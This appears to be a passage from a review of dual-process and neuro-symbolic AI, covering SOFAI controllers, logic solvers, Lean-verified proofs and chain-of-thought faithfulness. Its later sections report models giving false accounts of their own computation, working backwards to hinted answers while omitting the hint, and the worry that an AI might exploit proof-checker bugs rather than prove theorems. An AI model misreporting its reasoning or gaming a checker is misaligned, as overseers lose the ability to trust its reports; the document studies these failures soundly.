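DELTA is only a proposal so far. Lieto leaves open how to find the best-fitting theory and where to set the threshold for a good fit, and he reports no tests. The published pseudocode keeps the prototype when its theory's distance from the description is above the threshold, which is backwards unless "distance" means similarity.

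Lieto has aimed throughout to model human thought as well as to build useful systems. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models* (Donvito and Lieto, 2026) scores models of analogy and metaphor by how many mechanisms from psychological theories they implement, how general they are, and how closely their performance, including errors, matches people's. It classes language models as functional, meaning they produce human-like output by different mechanisms. By the standard of matching errors, the banana riddle counts against Dual-PECCS, because people did not make the same mistake.

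Other work from the group brings typicality into the logic itself. The designers of Dual-PECCS had avoided this because they thought reasoning about typicality in logic required too much computation to be practical. *A Description Logic Framework for Commonsense Conceptual Combination* (2018) attaches a probability above 0.5 to each typical property, such as 0.8 for "typical pets are affectionate" and 0.9 for "typical pets do not live in water". To combine "pet" and "fish", the method enumerates every selection of their typical properties. It calculates each selection's probability by multiplying together p for each property kept and 1 − p for each property dropped, where p is the probability attached to that property.

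Since every p is above 0.5, the selection that keeps every property is always the most probable. For pet fish, this selection has a probability of about 20%, but it is contradictory because fish live in water and typical pets do not. The method moves down the list to a consistent selection and concludes that a typical pet fish is scaly, not warm and not affectionate. All the selections with probabilities from 19.9% down to 0.16% are inconsistent, so the probabilities are more useful for ranking selections than for estimating how likely each one is. The amount of computation can also grow quickly, since each additional property doubles the number of selections, and ten properties give 1,024.

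Knowledge about what is typical becomes part of the declarative layer. A person can read, change or delete a statement such as "Typical pets are warm", and it still applies to other pets after the program has inferred that pet fish are an exception. But these statements are symbolic, and somebody has to supply both the properties and their probabilities.

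## Deciding when the slow component should act

Dual-PECCS runs an ontology check after every similarity search, which is practical because the check takes little computation. If a slow component takes seconds or minutes, running it every time cancels the advantage of having a fast one, so most hybrid systems use a controller to decide when to run it. This decision is difficult because the controller has to assess whether the fast component's answer is right without first working out the right answer.

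### What could trigger deliberation

Psychologists have several theories of how people decide when to deliberate. In *Dual-process theories of thought as potential architectures for developing neuro-symbolic AI models*, Gronchi and Perini (2024) suggest using these theories as designs for AI systems. In serial theories, such as Evans and Stanovich's, intuition supplies a default answer and deliberation may then intervene. A serial controller needs a signal about the fast answer alone, such as low confidence. In parallel theories, such as Sloman's, both processes start together, and the signal is a disagreement between their answers. This signal is more informative, but the system must run the slow process every time and needs a rule for combining the answers, such as CLARION's weighted sum.

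De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argues that the leading accounts of the switch from intuition to deliberation fail because they assume that intuition cannot produce the answers that deliberation does. If intuition offers only the biased answer, it gives no sign that a better one exists. If deliberation has to notice the error, it must already be running, so these accounts don't explain what started it. De Neys also finds no solid evidence for the assumption. In some of the relevant experiments, people answer very quickly and then take as long as they like to reconsider, and their quick answer is often correct.

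In his alternative, a conflict between quick intuitions triggers deliberation. Take the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers." The conclusion is true, but it does not follow from the premises, and a person may be drawn to both "valid" and "invalid". If "valid" has a strength of 0.9 and "invalid" 0.2, the person answers "valid". If the strengths are 0.6 and 0.5, uncertainty passes a threshold and the person stops to think. Detecting the conflict takes almost no extra processing, because both intuitions arise anyway.

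Newman and Thompson (2023), in *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring*, reply that dual-process theorists gave up the exclusivity assumption long ago, and that uncertainty in this sense is close to the opposite of the "feeling of rightness" in their own theory. A bigger problem for an engineer is that a wrong intuition with no rival doesn't trigger the slow component. Designers can create rivals by sampling several answers from a language model and comparing them, a technique that Gronchi and Perini liken to a related three-stage theory. But this won't catch a mistake that the model makes every time, because its answers will agree.

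### SOFAI's decision rule

*Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI), a serial design from researchers at IBM and several universities. SOFAI has fast solvers that rely on past experience, slow solvers that reason in several steps, and a separate controller. A new problem always triggers a fast solver, while a slow solver runs only if the controller calls it. The system also keeps models of the world, other agents, and itself. Its self-model records each past decision, which solver made it, and how well it turned out.

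In the version that the researchers tested, SOFAI moves across a grid one step at a time. The controller handles each move as follows:

1. Calculate trust in the fast solver, which is either its confidence in the proposed move or the share of its past moves that broke no constraint, whichever is lower.
2. If trust is above a set level of risk aversion, and the route so far has not gone worse than usual, accept the fast move.
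3. Otherwise, estimate the cost of the slow solver as its expected time divided by the time remaining. If the cost is above 1, there isn't enough time, so accept the fast move.
4. Occasionally, pick a solver at random, so that the system keeps gathering experience of both.
5. In all other cases, call the slow solver if the expected gain in reward is at least the cost minus a correction called reflection.

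Suppose the fast solver's confidence is 0.8, but only 60% of its past moves broke no constraint, so trust is 0.6. If risk aversion is 0.7, the controller considers the slow solver, which would need 20 of the remaining 100 milliseconds. Because this is 0.2 of the remaining time, the expected gain must reach 0.2 to justify calling the slow solver. If the expected gain is 0.15, the controller accepts the fast move. A reflection correction of 0.1 would lower the required gain to 0.1, and the controller would call the slow solver.

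The system in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* (Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues, 2025) reflects by reconsidering old decisions. After every 25 routes, it pauses and takes the most recent 20% of those it has stored. It keeps each route up to the first fast move, completes it with the slow solver alone, and compares the reward with that of the original route. If the slow versions earn higher rewards, the correction increases and the controller calls the slow solver more often.

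Fabiano and colleagues keep the controller separate so that designers can add or remove a solver without giving the other solvers information about it. A separate controller also lets someone adjust caution directly. When Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues raised risk aversion from 0 to 1, the share of slow moves rose from 22% to 34%, and the average number of broken constraints per route fell from 1.75 to 0.94.

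### The grid experiment

The researchers generated ten grids, each with 18 forbidden cells and four forbidden kinds of move. The system lost 4 points for every move and 50 for every broken constraint, and gained 10 for reaching the goal. One move in ten could end in the wrong cell. The system did not know where the goal or the constraints were, and it travelled each grid 500 times.

The fast solver looked up the move with the best expected reward in the system's records. To vary its competence, the researchers made it choose at random for a fixed share of its moves. The slow solver used a psychological model of choice in which attention switches between two aims, here obeying the constraints and keeping the route short. A preference for each move builds up until one passes a threshold.

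Although this solver deliberates in steps, it has no declarative layer. Its scores for each move come from earlier reinforcement learning on the grid, with and without the constraints. The experiment therefore tests a controller, but not the combination of subsymbolic and symbolic knowledge.

On its own, the slow solver averaged −208 points and 236 milliseconds per route. The other averages were:

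| Random moves by fast solver | Fast alone, points | Fast alone, ms | SOFAI, points | SOFAI, ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −3,245 | 0.3 | −213 | 207 |
| 50% | −721 | 1.6 | −146 | 110 |
| 25% | −453 | 1.3 | −122 | 70 |
| 0% | −622 | 26 | −156 | 100 |

SOFAI scored more points in less time than the slow solver alone, unless the fast solver was completely random. Adding the weaker, fast solver probably helps because it can repeat the slow solver's most successful moves and ignore the rest.

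However, the same article reports another set of runs in which the slow solver alone earned more points than SOFAI in 59 of 60 combinations of settings. The researchers used five versions of the fast solver and varied how readily the controller considered the slow solver, whether it used reflection, and whether there were three or four forbidden moves. With four forbidden moves, for example, the slow solver averaged −158 points in 101 milliseconds, while SOFAI's best average was −196 in 34 milliseconds. The article does not discuss this reversal. Scores also varied widely between routes, with a standard deviation of 404 points for the slow solver in that example. The experiments are good evidence that SOFAI saves time, but not that it makes better decisions than its slow solver.

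### How slow solutions become experience

When its fast solver made no random moves, SOFAI at first alternated between the fast and slow solvers. After about 150 routes, it consistently used the fast one more often. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues compare this shift to a person learning to read or drive.

After each successful route, the controller stores every move with its starting cell, penalty, result, computing time and the solver that chose it. The fast solver searches all these records, including the slow solver's moves, so it improves without retraining. It is also easier to correct than CLARION's network, because if the slow solver turned out to be faulty, somebody could find and delete the records it had produced. But a lookup table works only when the same situations recur, as they do on a small grid.

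Fabiano and colleagues also applied SOFAI to planning problems, such as stacking blocks in a given order, where the slow solver does use explicit statements. The fast solver was Plansformer, a language model fine-tuned to write plans. The controller simulated each plan, counted the goals it achieved, and called the slow solver, a conventional planning program, if the plan missed any goals and there was enough time.

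Plansformer alone solved 71% of the problems in an average of 2.2 seconds. The planner Fast Downward solved 76% in 17.1 seconds, often running out of time, and the two together solved 84% in 8.7 seconds. Another planner, LPG, solved every problem in 0.7 seconds, so this "slow" solver was faster than Plansformer, the "fast" one. Adding Plansformer to LPG increased the time to 2.4 seconds but raised the share of plans that were as short as possible from 46% to 76%.

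### Retrying with feedback

The original SOFAI gives the fast solver one attempt. Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, let it try again with feedback. In their system, SOFAI-LM, the fast solver S₁ is a language model that answers directly, and the slow solver is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps first. If x is the problem, M a memory of solved examples, yₜ the latest answer and F(yₜ) the feedback on it, the next answer is:

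yₜ₊₁ = S₁(x, M ∪ F(yₜ))

The loop ends when an answer passes the check. If the answers stop improving, or the model reaches a limit of up to 15 attempts, the controller calls the reasoning model.

One of the two test tasks was graph colouring. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by edges. The task is to colour the vertices with a limited number of colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. The score C is the share of edges whose ends have different colours. In the article's worked example, the first answer gives the same colour to both ends of 4 of the 12 edges, so C = 8/12 = 0.67. The feedback lists the clashing vertices, though the printed version omits one of the four clashes, and adds a correct colouring of a small part of the graph.

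The researchers generated 100 graphs of each size, from 5 to 25 vertices. The other task was DebugBench, a collection of programs with a deliberately inserted bug. The website LeetCode ran each repaired program on hidden tests and returned the share it passed, along with a failed test and its expected output. The main results, with Granite 3.3 8B as the fast model and DeepSeek R1 8B as the slow one, were:

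| Task | SOFAI-LM | Reasoning model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring solvable graphs with 25 vertices | 42% | 2% |
| Debugging Python | 70% | 37% |
| Debugging C++ | 73% | 40% |

The article is inconsistent about whether the reasoning model or the feedback loop is faster. For the largest graphs, it says the reasoning model is faster on average, but the next sentence says the loop takes much less time. Later it reports that the reasoning model takes significantly longer than SOFAI-LM. The supplement suggests that the result depends on the models and the size of the graph. When Granite was used as both the fast solver, with reasoning mode off, and the slow solver, with it on, the reasoning mode was faster on graphs of up to 15 vertices and the loop was faster from 20. The best version of the loop averaged 27 seconds on the largest graphs.

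Most of the gain probably comes from the exact checker. The fast model got up to 15 attempts with reliable feedback, while the reasoning model it was compared with got one attempt and no feedback. In the debugging task, the feedback even came from the tests that determined the final score. No experiment gave the reasoning model the same loop, so the results don't show that two models are better than one. Pairing Granite with itself also suggests that the gain comes from the checker, because the loop still won easily with the same underlying model in both roles.

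The reasoning model seems to have contributed very little on the largest graphs. Khandelwal and colleagues report a 42% success rate for both the best feedback loop and the complete system. Francesca Rossi, one of the researchers, says in IBM's *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?* that "looping once or twice is often enough". This broadly matches the experiments, in which the first five attempts brought the largest improvement, although the success rate kept rising up to 15 attempts.

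The score C is an exact check that a colouring is valid, but it cannot confirm that no valid colouring exists. That requires a solver that rules out every possibility, which a conventional program can do quickly for most graphs of 25 vertices. Such a program would have been a much better slow component than a language model that succeeds 2% of the time.

The researchers also tested what the controller should pass on when it switches from the fast model to the reasoning model. In debugging, the reasoning model did better when it received the failed attempts, but in graph colouring it did better with only the original problem. They conjecture that a failed attempt helps when the error is local, because most of the program is already right, and misleads when a correction may require changing the whole answer.

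### When the fast attempt pays for itself

*Dual Process Motion Planning* (Yan, Fabiano and Abate, 2026) provides a clearer test because it compares each pairing of a fast and a slow solver with the slow solver alone. Its system, Dual-MP, plans a robot's path around obstacles. A neural network proposes a path, and a program simulates it and accepts it only if it reaches the goal without a collision. Otherwise the controller calls one of two conventional solvers. Model predictive control (MPC) repeatedly optimises a whole stretch of the path ahead. The control barrier method (CBF) needs less computation and adjusts each step only enough to keep the robot clear of obstacles.

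The researchers tested 500 problems in each of six kinds of environment:

| Planner | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 36.4% | 0.23 s |
| CBF alone | 82.0% | 0.66 s |
| Network, then CBF | 84.1% | 0.98 s |
| MPC alone | 84.8% | 5.71 s |
| Network, then MPC | 85.1% | 4.98 s |

The fast attempt saved time with the expensive solver but wasted it with the cheap one. A little arithmetic explains most of this. If the fast component takes time f, the slow one takes time s, and the controller accepts a share p of the fast answers, the average time is:

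f + (1 − p) × s

This is less than s only if p is greater than f/s. With MPC, the break-even point is 0.23/5.71, or 4%, and the controller accepted about 28% of the network's paths. With CBF, the break-even point is 35%, and the controller accepted about 41%. The formula therefore predicts a small saving there too.

The formula is too optimistic because it assumes that accepted problems would have taken the slow solver an average amount of time. The network mostly solved open environments, which CBF also handles quickly. Pairing the network with CBF took longer on average than the two components' separate averages combined, so there must have been some further overhead. Pairing it with MPC cut the average time by more than half in open environments but barely reduced it in mazes. The slowest tenth of problems took this second pairing at least 8.1 seconds, compared with 7.1 for MPC alone,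 because on hard problems the robot first waits for the fast attempt to fail. A system with a strict deadline might therefore do better without the fast component.

The check tests only whether a path is safe and reaches the goal, so it accepted some paths that were worse than the ones MPC would have found. On a quality measure that combines path length, smoothness and distance from obstacles, MPC alone scored 0.84 and MPC paired with the network scored 0.78.

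Dual-MP also learns from slow solutions, but does so by retraining its network. After every 100 problems, the researchers collected situations in which the network had failed, used the slow solver to find the right actions, and trained the network on them. On 500 separate problems per environment, the network taught by CBF improved from 36% to 50%, while the one taught by MPC improved only from 26% to 30%, even though MPC is the better solver. In one environment, a series of walls with gaps, the MPC-taught network fell from 13% to 4%. Yan and colleagues explain that the network sees only its immediate surroundings, so it can learn CBF's small corrections but cannot reliably reproduce a plan that depends on the whole route.

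They also tried giving MPC the network's rejected path as a starting point. This saved no time overall and lowered the success rate on the hardest problems, apparently because it steered MPC towards the same dead ends. SOFAI-LM's failed colourings had a similar effect.

### Two networks or one

In all these systems, the components use different methods or have different amounts of time. *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* (Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines whether it helps to divide the work between two networks of the same kind. The base network predicts text. The coprocessor network reads the base's internal state and returns a few vectors, called latent tokens, which the base uses for its next predictions. The coprocessor is meant to reason in these vectors without writing down its steps.

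The researchers built on an earlier system in which only the coprocessor learned. Their best version trained both networks together, so that the base could learn to use the messages. They compared it with a single network that had the same number of extra tokens and about half as many trainable weights. Both designs used small language models, GPT-2 and Qwen-3, and the figures are percentages of correct answers:

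| Test | Two networks | One network |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K), GPT-2 | 31.5 | 26.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), Qwen-3 | 38.6 | 38.5 |
| Logical reasoning (ProsQA), GPT-2 | 99.0 | 97.7 |
| Logical reasoning (ProsQA), Qwen-3 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Average of five general tests, GPT-2 | 48.5 | 48.1 |
| Average of five general tests, Qwen-3 | 49.4 | 40.7 |

The single network scored nearly as well as the two networks on most tests. The exception was Qwen-3 on the general tests, where two networks led by almost nine points. This lead is hard to interpret because further training on ordinary text had lowered Qwen-3's scores, and the second network may have prevented part of that drop. The researchers also trained a single GPT-2 with as many weights as both networks together, and it predicted text better than the pair.

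The latent tokens had mostly failed to specialise. After general training, the few directions that captured almost all the variation in one token also captured, on average, 99% of the variation in any other. When the researchers penalised this overlap, accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle rose from 51.1% to 62.6%, but the system became worse at predicting ordinary text and did not improve on the school mathematics. Adding a second network does not by itself produce a division of labour, and the usual training objective may even discourage one.

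### Models that control their own effort

Reasoning models further weaken the case for separate components, because a single model can write many steps for a hard problem and few for an easy one. The essay *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop* suggests that the word "wait", which is common in these models' written reasoning, works as a stop signal that makes the model reconsider. This would mean that the controller is already inside the model. In 2024, Gronchi and Perini had asked what the symbolic process is for if a subsymbolic one can solve structured problems correctly.

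Self-control of this kind is still unreliable. According to the same essay, models tend to accept the result of a second line of thought even when it is worse than the first. Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026), in *Think²*, likewise describe models' ability to monitor, diagnose and correct their own errors as limited. A separate controller can help. *Meta-R1* (2025) adds one to a reasoning model and reports results up to 27.3% better than other methods, using 16% to 33% as many tokens as the unmodified model. But this supports building a better controller, not adding a second solver, and future models may learn to do the controller's job internally.

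If the slow component is only another network, a single model with adjustable effort will often be simpler and just as good. Using two networks may still save compute if the fast one needs much less than the slow one and enough of its answers pass a reliable check.

The case for invoking the slow component is stronger when it is a different kind of program from the model, such as a planner or a test suite. Such a program can reject an answer even when the model's confidence is high, because its check doesn't depend on the model's ability to evaluate its own answers. But somebody has to state the plan's goals or the test's expected outputs explicitly. For most everyday questions nobody has, so the controller must rely on the model's confidence and the agreement between its answers.

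## Statements written by language models as the declarative layer

Language models can now write the explicit statements that a slow component needs, whether in logic, a proof checker's language or ordinary English. This saves labour, but the statements can be false, mean something other than what the user intended, or have no influence on what the model does next.

### A world model that rejects sentences

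GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, gave the same wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle as most people. When Nye, Tessler and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, raised the total price to $1.20, $1.30 and $1.70, it answered 20, 30 and 70 cents. It was just subtracting the dollar each time (the right answers are 10, 15 and 35 cents). Models outgrew such puzzles long ago, but the system that Nye and colleagues built to compensate is still a clear example of the basic design. It writes a story one sentence at a time:

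1. GPT-3 proposes the next sentence.
2. GPT-3, now prompted with a few examples of translation, turns the sentence into a command such as "go(Daniel, patio)".
3. A small program, the world model, checks the command against its record of where everyone is and who is holding what.
4. If the command is possible, the program updates the record and keeps the sentence. Otherwise GPT-3 proposes another.

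Suppose Daniel has gone to the garden, Mary has travelled to the office, and Daniel has grabbed the apple. GPT-3 then proposes "Mary dropped the apple there." The program rejects this sentence because the record shows that Daniel has the apple. In a test of 50 stories, the program rejected 53% of the sentences GPT-3 proposed.

The researchers also asked 200 questions about where an object was at the end of a story. GPT-3 alone answered 29% correctly. When it only translated the sentences and the program worked out the answer, the score was 100%. GPT-3 could evidently interpret each sentence, but it couldn't keep track of the consequences. Replacing the program with a neural network trained to judge whether one text follows from another reduced the score to 32.5%.

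For more natural stories about families, the world model was a set of rules in a logic solver, for example that a person's uncle cannot also be their parent. With up to ten attempts per sentence, the share of stories with no detected contradiction rose from 36% to 94%. The same rules filtered and scored the stories, so the score was bound to rise. Better evidence comes from eighty participants who compared rejected sentences with their replacements and preferred the replacement in about four cases out of five. When a neural network rejected the sentences instead, their preference was close to chance.

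Nye and colleagues wrote these rules by hand, and the program detects only contradictions about things it tracks. They recommend the method for cases with a few critical constraints that people can state, such as the schedule in a discussion of a team's plans.

### Translating problems into logic

Later systems also let the model write the constraints. In Embodied-LM, which Olivier and Bouraoui (2025), in *Towards a Neurosymbolic Reasoning System Grounded in Schematic Representations*, describe as a proof of concept, GPT-4 turns a puzzle into a logic program and a solver derives the answer. One puzzle concerns five vehicles at an antique car show:

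- The truck is newer than the limousine.
- The motorcycle is older than the sedan.
- No other vehicle is as old as the station wagon.
- The sedan is older than the limousine.

GPT-4 represents the vehicles' ages as positions on a line, so that "older" becomes "further left", and the solver looks for coordinates that satisfy every statement. The only possible order, from oldest to newest, is station wagon, motorcycle, sedan, limousine, truck, so the motorcycle is the second-oldest. The system answered 91% of such puzzles correctly.

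The geometry resembles a conceptual space, but the solver can also leave a fact undecided, which a single point in such a space cannot do. In a puzzle about three houses, it found two arrangements that differed in who owned the dog and who owned the fox, but the Greek owned the zebra in both. The system reports only what is true in every arrangement, so it could name the zebra's owner without guessing who owned the dog or the fox.

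The solver's conclusions follow from the program, but the program may not match the puzzle. Embodied-LM prompts GPT-4 for a new program, up to three attempts in all, if the last one contains a syntax error or a contradiction. If GPT-4 reversed the second statement, making the sedan older than the motorcycle, the program would contain neither. The sedan would then be older than the motorcycle, the limousine and the truck, so the solver would validly deduce from the program that the sedan is the second-oldest vehicle, which is the wrong answer to the puzzle.

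Errors in the logic that language models write are a common difficulty. Olivier and Bouraoui cite 2023 work in which logic programs written by language models often needed human correction. They also cite Logic-LM++, a 2024 system that compares alternative translations because a well-formed translation can still have the wrong meaning.

### Proofs checked by Lean

This division of labour has gone furthest in mathematics. Lean is a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs, with a large library of checked mathematics called Mathlib. Every proof must pass Lean's kernel, a small program that checks each step.

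For instance, a proof that the square of an even number n is even can start from n = 2k and supply the number 2k², because n² = 4k² = 2 × 2k². If a model supplied 2k instead, the kernel would reject the proof, since 2 × 2k is 4k, not 4k². The model may find the right number by association, by trial and error or by luck. The kernel only has to check the proof, which takes no mathematical intuition.

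On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had spent months working on it with the company's model, Claude, and he published it as 17 million lines of Lean. Lean's users certified it the next day in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They followed four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard:

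- **Is the formal statement right?** Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. As Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe, people had written it before the proof existed.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled all of it and got the same result.
- **Does the code prove that statement?** The communities put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
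- **Is the proof valid?** Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

Other mathematicians ran their own checks. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added an extra assumption. One independent checker went through the 1,484,729 declarations they rest on. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also compared the Mathlib files with the official copies byte for byte, which rules out a proof that succeeds because someone altered a definition.

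Several checkers are necessary because the kernel is a program and can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that people began to worry that a model might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. He hasn't seen an agent try this without being asked to, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof (assuming ordinary set theory is sound). Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

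### The wrong statement and the unreadable proof

Lean can check that a statement has been proved, but the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that it cannot check whether the statement is the one intended. Buzzard gives the example of an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, so trying to would reveal the error.

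An error in the other direction is more dangerous. If the statement requires positive numbers but also, by mistake, that c is smaller than a, then cⁿ is smaller than aⁿ and the equation cannot hold. A model could prove this in a few lines and Lean would accept the proof, although it would establish almost nothing about Fermat's theorem.

A formal statement is easy to read when it depends on a few well-tested definitions, as the Riemann hypothesis does. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formalised and proved, is much harder because understanding its statement requires about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully. He considers the proof the strongest evidence that the definitions are correct, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made such a delicate theorem false.

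A more basic mismatch occurs when the code is about a different result. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 theorems in October 2026, and the Xena post estimates that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. For a paper on Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, the headline theorem in the code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code covered the main theorem.

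A proof can also be correct and correctly stated without anyone being able to follow it. Alpöge released no paper, and *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length of a written version as about 60,000 pages. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines of code, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein has used three AI systems to help write a guide for mathematicians, but its 265-page draft still reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions that it does not prove.

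A Lean library works very well as a declarative layer. Its statements have names, combine by strict rules, and determine what the kernel accepts. If someone changes a definition, recompiling shows which later proofs no longer work, though a person or a model then has to repair them. The library's weakness is readability, because anyone who knows Lean can read a single line but may still not understand why the theorem is true.

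Outside mathematics, the hard part is usually establishing that the premises are true. If a system's knowledge includes the statement that a certain mushroom is edible, Lean can confirm that "the mushroom is safe to cook" follows from that knowledge, but not that the mushroom is edible.

### Written reasoning and the process behind it

The validity of a Lean proof doesn't depend on how the model found it. Reasoning in ordinary language has no equivalent of Lean's proof checker, so people often treat it as a record of how the model reached its answer and judge the answer by that record. This is reasonable only if the record is accurate.

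Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case where a model's explanation of its method did not match its computation. The researchers traced which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku influenced one another as it added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that computed its last digit exactly. For example, if the first path puts the sum between 88 and 97 and the second gives a last digit of 5, the answer must be 95. When asked how it had done this, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

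Other models also have their own methods of addition. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports largely separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds. To find out how these circuits handle carrying, the researchers copied the tens circuit's activity from 347 + 482 = 829 into the calculation 347 + 231 = 578. The answer should change to 628 if the tens circuit also passes on the carry, and to 528 if it handles only the tens digit. They conclude that the model probably handles carrying by a separate mechanism.

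A model can give a false explanation of how it reached an answer and still answer reliably. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B that handles addition in many forms, including sums with months, weekdays and times of day. The circuit's generality is a good reason to trust the model on sums it has never seen, as long as it keeps using the circuit. If the model said that it carried the 1, that explanation would not be a reason to trust it on new sums, and it would not help anyone predict the model's mistakes.

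Claude explained the sum after giving the answer. Reasoning models write their steps first, and these steps can influence the answer because they become part of the input for everything that follows. The written steps sometimes clearly correspond to computation inside the model. When Claude wrote out how to find the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. But when the problem needed the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and produced steps that led to the hinted answer.

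These are individual cases, and Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of what the model computes. Understanding the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words also took a few hours of human effort. Researchers have had to use indirect tests to estimate how often written reasoning is misleading.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models ordinary questions in pairs, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. A model that keeps answering "yes"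 to both, with a plausible argument each time, is probably justifying an answer it was already biased towards. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini but 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

The same model looks unfaithful in one test and almost perfectly faithful in the other because the tests measure different things. The hint test adds an influence and counts how often the text omits it, while the paired questions detect only influences strong enough to make the model contradict itself. Neither gives a general rate of faithfulness. Both sets of models are old, but caution is still warranted because a coherent argument may omit what decided the answer.

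### Written reasoning and the five requirements

A sentence of written reasoning can be judged as a claim about its subject or as a description of how the model reached its answer. For example, "6 plus 9 is 15, so carry the 1" is correct arithmetic but a false description of what Claude did. A declarative layer mainly needs statements about the world, so written reasoning can be *readable* even when it misdescribes the model. Such reasoning loses this advantage when someone reads it to find out what the system relies on.

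The sentences are only partly *separable*. A person can delete one, but later sentences may restate it or implicitly depend on it, and nothing records the connections. *Causal use* varies. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues altered written steps to see whether the answer changed accordingly, and found that models relied heavily on the steps in some tasks and hardly at all in others. If a model cannot solve a problem without writing, the text must carry some of the information, but not every sentence necessarily matters.

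Ordinary language easily expresses roles, beliefs about beliefs, negation and abstract concepts, most of which are difficult to represent in conceptual spaces. But *composable* statements must also support inferences based on their form, and no rule forces a language model to draw only valid ones. Like people, it may accept an invalid argument because the conclusion sounds true.

*Editing* can be as simple as typing a correction. Of the systems discussed so far, this comes closest to McCarthy's advice taker, the program that people could improve by telling it things. But the correction lasts only while it is in the model's input. The old fact remains in the network's weights, much as a habit remains in CLARION's network after someone deletes the matching rule, and the model may still reason from that fact in a step where the correction isn't mentioned.

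Written reasoning is useful for keeping notes, but it becomes much more like a declarative layer when a separate program requires the system's output to be consistent with it. In Nye and colleagues' system, the network proposes sentences for a story, and such a program rejects any that contradict the record.

### Symbols as descriptions of thought

These results fit the earlier proposal in *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (Silver and Mitchell, 2023) that symbols are primarily tools for communication, which let one agent pass on knowledge without the other having to acquire it through experience. People also use symbols to communicate with themselves when they describe, justify and guide their own thinking, but the thinking itself consists of subsymbolic patterns of activity. On this view, Claude's account of carrying the 1 poorly describes a process that never contained those symbols.

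Silver and Mitchell distinguish a network's representation of a symbol, such as the written word "peach", from its representation of the concept, the fruit. Brain imaging suggests that the two representations differ in people. About 100 to 150 milliseconds after a written word appears, researchers can tell its length from brain activity, but by 300 milliseconds they no longer can. Information about meaning appears gradually. Researchers can detect whether the word names a living thing at about 150 to 200 milliseconds, and whether it names something graspable at 200 to 250. The later pattern of brain activity is much the same for an English word, its Portuguese equivalent and a picture of what the word names.

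Similarly, when Anthropic researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active, and the model then translated the result into the language of the question.

This is good evidence that concepts have representations separate from particular words, but weaker evidence about reasoning, because the participants were looking at single nouns. A person who recognises "peach" without relying on the word may still need words or other symbols to work out a tax bill. Word length is also a visual property, so its disappearance from the signal doesn't mean that the brain has stopped using the symbol.

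Silver and Mitchell also give symbols a second function, constraining learning, which matters more for engineering than the first. A child who hears the same word for a robin and a penguin has a reason to look for what they share, and would otherwise need more experience to group them. CLARION's top-down learning, in which a rule trains the network, works in a similar way. A declarative layer that limits what the system can learn or do could therefore be useful even if it never constitutes the system's thinking. The Riemann proof is an extreme case, since the kernel contributed none of Claude's ideas but its checks determined which were accepted.

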